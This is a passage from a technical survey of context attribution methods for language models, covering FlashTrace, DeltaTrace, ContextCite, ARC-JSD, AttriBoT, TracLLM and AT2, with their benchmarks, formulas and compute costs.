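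The memory needed to store the attention weights grows with the square of the total length. At two bytes each, the weights take about 2.5 gigabytes in the standing example, but they would take about 200 gigabytes at 10,000 tokens. FlashTrace can recompute them layer by layer instead of storing them. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, this lowered peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 gibibytes and raised the time from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds.

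FlashTrace attributed a 5,000-token response in under 20 seconds. Information Flow Routes (IFR), the earlier method it builds on, took over 38 minutes because Pan and colleagues ran it once per response token. FlashTrace's speed advantage depends on the length of the target. On question-answering examples with 4,096 tokens of context, AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds and FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds. AttnLRP can also handle a long target in one pass, because its modified gradient of a sum is the sum of the modified gradients.

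Pan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using 13 sets of retrieval, mathematics and question-answering tasks. FlashTrace had a lower RISE than IFR on 11 of them and tied on one, but had a lower MAS on only seven. The second round, which is meant to solve the problem of long reasoning, made almost no difference on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions. Adding it changed RISE from 0.127 to 0.128 and MAS from 0.209 to 0.205. A slower version that traces every reasoning token separately reached 0.116 and 0.193, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.7.

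Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Evidence* that FlashTrace follows too few of the routes through the reasoning. In one of their examples, a model identifies an officer in a picture partly by his cap. Direct attribution ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following only the highest-scored route ranks it 51st, and adding up all routes ranks it 2nd. On MMStar, a visual reasoning benchmark, FlashTrace had a slightly better RISE score than AttnLRP when text and image tokens were ranked together (0.204 against 0.219; lower is better), but a slightly worse one for image tokens alone (0.394 against 0.384). The paper's seven baselines did not include IG.

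Pan and colleagues included IG only in the timing comparison. It ran out of memory on most examples, on a machine with 400 gigabytes, so they could not compute its RISE or MAS. AttnLRP also needs a backward pass and finished on the same tasks, which suggests that IG ran out of memory because many gradients were run in parallel, not because a single step needs too much. Pan and colleagues also state that IG can take over 10 hours for a response of 5,000 tokens. That applies to scoring each token separately, since 50 steps are enough for the log-probability of the whole response. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* applies IG to long reasoning to measure each token's influence on the final answer.

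### DeltaTrace uses slopes between two runs

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the backward pass but keeps IG's comparison with a baseline. The method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with every token under study replaced by the end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference in the response's total log-probability, $\Delta F$, among those tokens. Because this total includes every response token, a single backward pass covers both the reasoning and the answer.

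That pass goes back through the model as usual, but replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs. For an activation function with input $a$ and output $h$,

$$m_a = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}\, m_h,$$

where 1 marks the original run, 0 marks the masked run, and $m$ is the slope of the final score with respect to each quantity. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0.5 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0.5 to 1. The slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 1.5 gives 0.5, as IG does. The identity rule of LRP corresponds to the special case in which the activation function's input and output are both zero in the baseline run.

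When an operation multiplies two changing quantities, DeltaTrace multiplies each quantity's change by the other's average across the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while the value it multiplies rises from 2 to 4. The product rises by 1.8, from 0.2 to 2.0. The change in the weight accounts for $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ of this increase, and the change in the value accounts for $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Softmax and normalisation have their own exact rules. At the embeddings, DeltaTrace multiplies each slope by the difference between the actual and the masked token's embedding. The resulting scores are signed and add up to $\Delta F$.

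DeltaTrace therefore satisfies completeness, but it does not always agree with IG. For the product of three inputs that each rise from 0 to 1, IG gives each input 1/3. DeltaTrace's rule gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. This violates the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same scores.

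DeltaTrace's two forward runs and reverse pass take about as much computation as four forward passes. It also recomputes both runs' activations one layer at a time, which may add the equivalent of another two. Because it processes attention in small blocks, its extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text, although the arithmetic still grows quadratically. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds and used 18.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace with one recursive round.

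Liang and colleagues used the same 13 tasks as Pan and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on ten tasks and the lowest MAS on eleven. These are some of the RISE results, where lower is better:

| Task | Leave-one-out over sentences | AttnLRP | IFR | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve values for 8 keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
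| Retrieve 8 values for one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

FlashTrace was the only baseline for DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that replaces some of its attention with a recurrent memory. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE on nine tasks and a lower MAS on twelve. On MATH, for example, its RISE was 0.264, compared with 0.378 for FlashTrace.

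The older methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Their figures match those of Pan and colleagues apart from rounding, and Pan and colleagues used these methods to explain only the final answer, whereas RISE and MAS measured the effect on the reasoning and answer together. This mismatch matters most for leave-one-out, because removing a sentence from the prompt barely changes the answer when the model can still get it from the reasoning. The table therefore doesn't show that FlashTrace or DeltaTrace finds important sentences better than leave-one-out applied to the whole response. The comparison between FlashTrace and IFR is fairer, because FlashTrace scored 0.127 on MoreHopQA even when it explained only the answer.

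Scores also depend heavily on how the test is set up. In one task, the model follows a chain of variable assignments, and each method is scored on how many of the relevant tokens it ranks in its top 10%. Pan and colleagues found 21% of the relevant tokens with AttnLRP and 70% with FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues, who ranked only the tokens in the passage itself, found 83% with AttnLRP, 72% with FlashTrace and 94% with DeltaTrace. In Pan and colleagues' test, AttnLRP had probably given high scores to the question or instructions, which Liang and colleagues excluded. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several passages, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of examples and DeltaTrace in 85.4%.

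RISE and MAS also somewhat favour DeltaTrace, because they mask tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline. Liang and colleagues cite IG but do not test it. With that token's embedding as the baseline and the whole response as the target, IG would divide the same $\Delta F$ among the same tokens. At 50 steps, this would take about 150 forward passes per example, which is feasible for the roughly 1,000-token prompts in most of these tasks.

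## How few removals of context are enough?

Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and reruns the model, which measures the effect of the removal, whereas a gradient only estimates it. For the 50 sentences in the standing example, this requires 51 forward passes, which take 17 times as much compute as gradient times input. Doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the compute, because it doubles both the number of runs and the amount of text each run processes.

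### Removing half the sentences at once

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many sentences in each run and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. Keep or delete each sentence at random, with equal probability, and record the choice as a list $v$ of ones and zeros.
2. Run the model on the remaining context and record the probability $p(v)$ of the original response.
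3. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result of each run from the sentences it kept.

The formula is called a surrogate model, because it stands in for the language model:

$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the response. A sum of weights can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it fits log-odds more easily than probabilities. A long response usually has a very low probability, which makes its log-odds and log-probability nearly equal. At a probability of 0.00003, both are about −10.4.

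With 32 runs and 50 weights, infinitely many formulas fit the data perfectly. ContextCite selects one with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if the response depends on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this condition on news summaries and Wikipedia questions, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. The number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long contexts. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences accounted for most of the variation. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, as it would be in a linear formula.

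The effects of removing sentences are not always additive. The table below compares two invented cases. In one, sentences A and B state the same fact, and either is enough for the answer. In the other, they state different facts, and both are needed for the answer. For simplicity, the scores are differences in probability, and the linear fit has no LASSO penalty.

| | Same fact stated twice | Two facts, both needed |
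|---|---|---|
| Probability with A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability with only A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with only B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each sentence | 0 | 0.8 |
| Surrogate weight of each sentence | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The surrogate weight of A is the average probability with A minus the average without it. This weight is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when the sentences state the same fact, and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 when the answer needs both. Fitting log-odds instead gives 2.2 in both cases.

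Like IG, the surrogate gives credit to both copies of a repeated fact, which leave-one-out misses. But the surrogate weights are the same in the two cases, so you can't tell from them whether deleting one sentence would change the answer. The weights also shrink as a fact is repeated more often: each copy would get 0.2 with three copies and 0.1 with four.

### ARC-JSD measures the whole distribution

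Li and colleagues went back to removing one sentence at a time, but changed what they measured. Leave-one-out looks only at the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the model's whole next-token distribution with and without sentence $i$, and adds up the differences over the response:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_t \text{JSD}(P_t \,\|\, P_t^{-i}).$$

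Here $P_t$ is the distribution at response token $t$ with the full context, and $P_t^{-i}$ is the distribution without sentence $i$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ uses their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero for identical distributions and never exceeds 1 bit, so no single token can dominate the sum. Suppose removing a sentence lowers the probability of "21" from 0.6 to 0.02. If we group all other tokens together, the JSD is 0.34 bits. If the probability fell to 0.00002 instead, the JSD would be only 0.40 bits, while the drop in log-probability would triple from 3.4 to 10.3 nats. Because the JSD is never negative, a sentence that distracts the model from its answer can get the same score as one that supports it, whereas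 leave-one-out would give them opposite signs.

Li and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma2 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. Contexts averaged 4.8 sentences in TyDi QA, 51.1 in HotpotQA and 93.6 in MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages. The average gain of about 10.7% in matching annotated sentences, mentioned earlier, comes from MuSiQue. It could be a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. For example, a baseline accuracy of 60% would rise to 70.7% in the first case and 66.4% in the second.

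The comparison does not show why ARC-JSD did better. The baselines were ContextCite, MIRAGE and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to the logits through the layers. They did not include plain leave-one-out, so the gain may come from removing sentences one at a time rather than from the JSD. Li and colleagues did compare the JSD with four other distances between distributions and found that it gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. Agreement with annotators is also only indirect evidence of what caused a response.

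Li and colleagues' compute comparison overstates ARC-JSD's advantage over ContextCite. ARC-JSD runs the model once for each of the $|C|$ sentences in the context, and each run processes about $|C|$ sentences, so its compute is proportional to $|C|^2$, as they state. ContextCite's compute with $n$ runs should be proportional to $n|C|$, but their table has $n^2$. On MuSiQue, the table therefore implies that ContextCite uses 7.5 times as much compute as ARC-JSD with 256 runs, and about a ninth as much with 32 runs. The correct ratios are 2.7 and about a third. The ratio of 2.7 is close to the speedup of up to three times that they report.

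Even these ratios slightly overstate ContextCite's compute, because each of its runs deletes about half the context. If we ignore the question and the response, its 256 runs on MuSiQue process only about 1.4 times as much text as ARC-JSD does. In the standing example, ContextCite's 32 short runs take about as much compute as 17 or 18 full forward passes. ARC-JSD takes 51 forward passes, the same as leave-one-out. ARC-JSD saves compute only compared with ContextCite at a high number of runs.

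### AttriBoT makes each removal cheaper

Leave-one-out repeats a lot of work. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to avoid it.

The first is caching. A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting a sentence changes nothing that the model computed for the text before it. AttriBoT stores the keys and values, the vectors that attention heads read from each position, and reuses them up to the deleted sentence. If the deleted sentence is the last of 50, the model reruns only the question and the response. On average, caching avoids half of the work on the context. In the standing example, it would reduce 50 removals from about 49 full forward passes to 27, if we ignore the length of the question. Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.6 times, and the scores were the same apart from rounding errors. ContextCite would gain little from caching,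 because half of its runs delete the first sentence.

Starting with larger pieces also reduces compute. Suppose the 50 sentences form ten paragraphs of five. AttriBoT removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the largest effects, and then removes their ten sentences one at a time from this shortened context. The ten long runs and roughly ten short ones take about as much compute as 12 full-context forward passes. This method assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

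Shortening the context can change the scores, though. If two paragraphs state the same fact and AttriBoT keeps only one, a sentence in that paragraph that scored zero in the full context may now score highly.

Using a smaller model of the same family saves the most computation. AttriBoT gives the small model the large model's response and measures how the probability of that response changes with each removal. On HotpotQA, scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. The small model's scores can also be used to choose a shortlist of sources for the large model to score again. The ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of the sources with unusually large effects on the large model.

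Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out over 300 times faster. At that speed, attributing the running example would take less compute than a single forward pass of the large model. Liu and colleagues tested the shortcuts on about 3,000 questions from three datasets, with 38 to 50 sources per context on average. They measured how highly each method ranked the sources with unusually large leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less compute. But this test treats leave-one-out as the correct answer. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, as the repeated-fact example shows, so it would lose some accuracy here even with unlimited runs.

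A small model may also depend on context that the large one does not need. If the large model has memorised a fact and the small one has not, removing the sentence that states it will affect only the small model. The high correlations suggest that this was uncommon on these questions, which came with documents containing the answers. Proxies from a different model family were somewhat less accurate.

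### Searching for the sources that matter

Other methods use the results of early removals to decide what to remove next. TracLLM, as Trinh and colleagues describe it, splits the context in half, scores both halves, and keeps splitting the highest-scoring pieces until only single sources remain. If it keeps three pieces at each level, it scores about 30 pieces for 50 sentences and 54 for 1,000. Each piece needs two runs, so 50 sentences would take about 60 runs, no fewer than leave-one-out, while 1,000 sentences would take just over 100 instead of 1,001.

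One of the two runs removes the piece from the full context, as leave-one-out does. The other gives the model that piece alone and measures how much more likely the response becomes than with no context. TracLLM doubles the first score and keeps the larger of the two. If a fact appears twice, and removing either copy has no effect but either copy alone raises the response's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, each copy scores $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. TracLLM can therefore find repeated facts that leave-one-out misses.

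*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* estimates how useful each source is and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. For each run, it chooses sources that are likely to support the response or that it has not tested enough. The runs therefore concentrate on plausible sources, whereas ContextCite tests all sources equally often.

Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM on the two standard measures, the top-1 drop and LDS. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, removing the top-ranked source lowered the response's log-probability by 92.2 for AttriBoT, 88.7 for TracLLM and 45.2 for ContextCite. ContextCite had the highest LDS at 0.87, followed by AttriBoT at 0.85 and TracLLM at 0.81. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours the method that resembles it. The top-1 drop is a leave-one-out score, and LDS uses random removals, as ContextCite does.

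Their results for LLaMA-3-8B need more caution. ContextCite had a top-1 drop of 41.7 on that model, while AttriBoT's was only 23.3. No method can beat exact leave-one-out at $k=1$, so either AttriBoT's shortcuts lost accuracy or the two methods explained different responses.

### A guarantee that does not depend on context length

None of these methods guarantees how close its scores will be to the true effects. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee for leave-one-out, under an assumption about the model.

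They attach a dial $w_i$ to each source, which runs from 0 when the source is fully present to 1 when it is removed. In between, the model partly masks its attention to the source. The response's log-probability is then a smooth function $\phi(w)$ of all the dials, which we can write as a Taylor series around the full context:

$$\phi(w) = \phi(0) + \sum_i a_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} w_i w_j + \dots$$

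To find the effect of removing source $i$, we set $w_i$ to 1 and every other $w_j$ to 0. The effect is then $a_i + A_{ii}$ plus higher-order terms that involve only source $i$. One backward pass computes every first-order term $a_i$. The gradient methods in the previous section use only these first-order terms, which is why saturation makes them inaccurate.

Computing every $A_{ij}$ would take too much work, but the method needs only the entries $A_{ii}$. It draws a random number $g_j$ for each source, with a mean of 0 and a mean squared size of 1. Differentiating the gradient along this random direction gives, for every source $i$ at once, a value proportional to

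$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, g_j = A_{ii}\, g_i + \text{terms from the other sources}.$$

Multiplying this by $g_i$ turns the first term into $A_{ii} g_i^2$, which averages to $A_{ii}$, while the other terms average to zero. (The actual method uses complex numbers, which also work for higher-order terms.) The method repeats this for many directions, discards the most extreme results and averages the rest. Finally, it removes the sources with the noisiest estimates one by one and measures their effects directly.

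If the model is stable, the estimates for all sources are within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with a probability of 99%. The number of calls to the model grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many calls, but the number of sources does not appear in the formula. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the same kinds of calls can do better by more than a constant factor.

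Stability means that the terms of the Taylor series shrink quickly. If $T^{(r)}$ contains all the coefficients of degree $r$, then the square root of the sum of their squares must satisfy

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every positive $B$. The function $\alpha$ must not grow with the length of the context. The error in the estimates is at most $\varepsilon \cdot \alpha(4)$, so the guarantee is weak if $\alpha(4)$ is large.

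For now, the result is mainly theoretical. With the constants in the proof, the method needs more than 13,000 calls at $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and 99% confidence. If the context has fewer sources than that, the method runs leave-one-out instead. Many of the calls compute several orders of derivatives, and those calls take more compute than a forward pass. But constants in such proofs are often far from the best possible, and Liaw and colleagues used only eight random directions in their experiment.

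That experiment used one prompt with 12 short passages and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The question was what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated, and only the seventh passage contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues measured the effect of that passage directly and estimated the rest. The coefficients shrank over the first four degrees, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an older sketching method. But they checked this with the seventh passage always present, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model is stable without it. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that removing all 12 passages one by one may be faster.

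The guarantee also applies only to leave-one-out scores, which miss repeated facts.

### What if the model already knows the answer?

A supporting sentence can also score near zero if the model has memorised the fact it states. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away this page, although a reader needs it to check the answer.

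To test this, Trinh and colleagues controlled the models' prior knowledge by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. This raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3-8B on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context from six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection that the model had not seen in fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined the passages into one document and kept track of where each began.

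They defined four metrics:

- The base-model context attribution score (BCS) measures whether the top-ranked passages are sufficient and necessary for correct answers, using the model before fine-tuning.
- Cross-model attribution consistency (CAC) compares the rankings before and after fine-tuning, with most of the weight on the top places.
- The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so it is high only if both are high.
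- Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as coming from the fine-tuning texts or from the unseen ones. Guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no context and 80% with the full context, a gain of 40 points. If the top-ranked passage alone gives 70%, it recovers 30 of those points, so its sufficiency is 0.75. If removing that passage from the full context lowers accuracy to 60%, 20 of the 40 points are lost, so its necessity is 0.5. BCS is the geometric mean of the two, $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.5} \approx 0.61$.

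The fourth method in the comparison, TokenShapley, doesn't measure changes in the response's probability. It compares the model's internal vector for each response token with those for the context tokens, and divides the credit among the most similar ones. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when each method selects one passage:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
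| ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine combinations of model and number of passages. This may be because one of TracLLM's two scores tests whether a passage is enough on its own. For LLaMA-3-8B, most of the sufficiency and necessity values are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they were computed from few questions.

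CAC ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all models and methods. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some rankings after fine-tuning matched the originals barely better than chance. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on what the model knows. The scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation, while those of TokenShapley barely changed. TokenShapley's stability is of little use if its scores are inaccurate, and its LDS on HotpotQA was only 0.12 with the same model. The test lacks a control in which the model learns unrelated texts, so some of the change in the rankings may come from fine-tuning itself, or from near-ties between six passages that are all relevant.

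No method had an SSP above 0.52. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because SSP uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without any context. The model therefore needs none of the six passages, including the three it has never seen, and removing any of them should have little effect. Even perfectly measured removal scores would contain little information about where a passage came from.

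Whether a low score is an error depends on what we want the score to measure. Trinh and colleagues distinguish between the contribution of a passage's text and that of the knowledge it contains. They want a passage that supports a correct answer to score highly even if the model also has that knowledge in its weights. Under the contributive definition, the low score is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state in the ContextCite paper that an answer from memory should not be attributed to any part of the context. Li and colleagues likewise propose reporting that the model used no passage if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. However, their score is a sum over response tokens, so this condition is harder to meet for longer responses.

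A low leave-one-out score doesn't prove that a passage is irrelevant. If every sentence has a low score, we can narrow down the reason with one more forward pass, measuring the probability of the original response with the whole context removed. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model didn't need the context. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the response did depend on the context, and the individual scores were probably low because several sentences provide the same information.

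## Can attention weights show which parts of the context mattered?

A model already computes attention weights while generating a response, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. In the running example, 1,024 heads each assign a weight to 1,000 context tokens for each of 100 response tokens, which gives about 100 million weights. The simplest score, known as average attention, is calculated by averaging these weights over heads and response tokens, then adding up the results for the tokens in each context sentence.

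Averaging gives every head the same influence, regardless of what the head does. Suppose one head copies the field-goal distances, with a weight of 0.6 on the field-goal sentence and 0.1 on the recap's opening sentence. Three other heads use the opening sentence as an attention sink, with weights of 0.5 on it and 0.05 on the field-goal sentence. The average weight is then 0.19 on the field-goal sentence and 0.40 on the opening sentence, which contributed nothing. For the real answer about Rackers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest.

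An attention weight also refers to a position, not to the word at that position. By the middle layers, the vector at a full stop may contain information from the whole sentence before it, so a head that attends to the full stop may be using that information. Similarly, a head that attends to the word "touchdown" may be using something that earlier layers moved there.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions before today's language models existed. Many text classifiers then used a recurrent network, which read the text word by word in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and researchers often presented the weights as an explanation of the prediction.

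In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. On film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts from two sports newsgroups, both values were below 0.15. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processed each word separately, the τ with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer.

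Jain and Wallace also changed the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to the word "waste". They found another set of weights that focused on "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights on this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In every dataset, they found examples where very different weights gave almost the same output. Shuffling changed the output more when a few words were decisive, as when the model inferred from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes.

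Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention weights by setting them to zero. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two of their tests. One compared the effect of zeroing the most attended words with that of zeroing random words, and the other counted how often the model's decision changed. The highest weight often had more effect than a lower one, but in many cases it had little effect. Even when zeroing weights from largest to smallest changed the decision faster than another ranking did, it often required zeroing too many words to give a useful explanation.

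Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words, and the model combines their weights into one number, so many different sets of weights can give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

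They then checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. Changing the weights on such a task is therefore a poor test of whether they explain the model's output.

In another experiment, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and fixed them in a simpler model that saw each word separately. They also trained an adversary, a single model that imitated the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. These are the simpler model's F1 scores with each set of weights:

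| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights were more useful than the simpler model's own learned weights, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three tasks but worked equally well for anemia.

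This experiment shows that attention finds informative words, but an informative word may not have affected a particular prediction. Attention's weak correlation with leave-one-out is more relevant to contributive attribution, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found that evidence convincing. However, both sides studied models with a single set of attention weights. A large language model has a thousand sets, and some may match the effects of removing text much better than others.

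*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this debate and concludes that attention is useful for generating hypotheses, which interventions must then test. AT2 uses interventions to find out which heads to trust.

### AT2 learns how much to trust each head

AT2 keeps the heads separate. For a source $s$ and a response $Y$, it first computes how much attention each head pays to the source, averaged over the response tokens:

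$$A_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} a^{\ell h}_{tj}.$$

Here $a^{\ell h}_{tj}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to context token $j$ when the model generates response token $t$. The score of the source is a weighted sum over all heads:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s).$$

Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, the same for every source and answer. If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 gives the same ranking as average attention. In the four-head example, a coefficient of 1 for the copying head and 0 for the other three would give the field-goal sentence a score of 0.6 and the opening sentence 0.1.

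Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from random removals:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a context and a response from the model.
2. For each example, make 32 random ablations. Each one removes every source with probability 1/2, by preventing all heads from attending to its tokens.
3. Record the probability of the original response under each ablation and convert it to log-odds.
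4. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the AT2 scores of the remaining sources.
5. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the measured log-odds.

If $r_i(\theta)$ is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured results across the ablations of example $i$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(\theta).$$

This is like fitting a surrogate in ContextCite, but the 1,024 coefficients belong to heads instead of sentences, so they also apply to new documents. Training starts with equal coefficients and takes 1,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 examples. During training, the sources are single tokens and the targets are sentences from the responses.

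Pearson correlation does not depend on scale, so multiplying every coefficient by ten leaves the loss unchanged. AT2 scores can therefore rank the sources of one answer but cannot give the size of their effects. We also cannot compare scores between answers, because a sentence that scores 0.3 in one answer may have had less effect than a sentence that scores 0.1 in another.

### How well AT2 predicts removals

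Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets, covering news summaries, multi-step questions, questions about long Wikipedia articles, and web search queries. They used 400 examples from each dataset, treated either sentences or single tokens as sources, and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS.

AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradient norm on both models. It performed about as well as surrogates fitted to many ablations of the same example; the comparison covered 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. Its advantage over average attention was clearest on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. In the earlier ContextCite tests, too, average attention came close to the surrogates on some models but was very inaccurate on others.

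Gradient norm represents the gradient methods poorly because its scores have no sign. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test AttnLRP or integrated gradients. The LDS also resembles AT2's training, since both remove sources at random. The top-5 drop is more independent evidence because it is measured by removing only the sources that AT2 ranks highest.

They also tested a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The sources included the model's own reasoning, and the target was its final response. On both reading and opinion questions, AT2 again beat both low-compute baselines and performed similarly to the surrogates. But it scores only what the final response attends to. If the response relies on a reasoning sentence that relies on the recap, AT2, unlike FlashTrace, does not trace the reasoning sentence back to the recap.

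The coefficients transferred well between these datasets. AT2 did about as well when it learned from a general collection of instructions as when it learned from the kind of task it was tested on. Coefficients learned with single tokens as sources also worked for whole sentences.

A more practical test used AT2 to shorten the context. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, the model's answers were better when it generated them again from only the highest-scored passages than when it used the full context. The improvement was larger than when passages were chosen using average attention or a surrogate fitted to 32 ablations.

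Attention weights limit what AT2 can learn. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that these weights do not reflect interactions between sources. Attention also contributes to the whole predicted distribution, not just to the token the model writes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, and AT2 may then attribute the response "cat" partly to the evidence for "dog".

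### When AT2 pays for itself

Efficient implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, do not store the full set of weights, so AT2 has to recompute the ones it needs from the vectors saved at each layer. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, recomputing them was still more than twice as fast as a forward pass and more than eight times as fast as a backward pass.

The training takes about 64,000 forward passes, from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. At half a forward pass per answer, AT2 breaks even with the alternatives after roughly this many answers:

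| Alternative | Forward passes per answer | Answers to break even |
|---|---|---|
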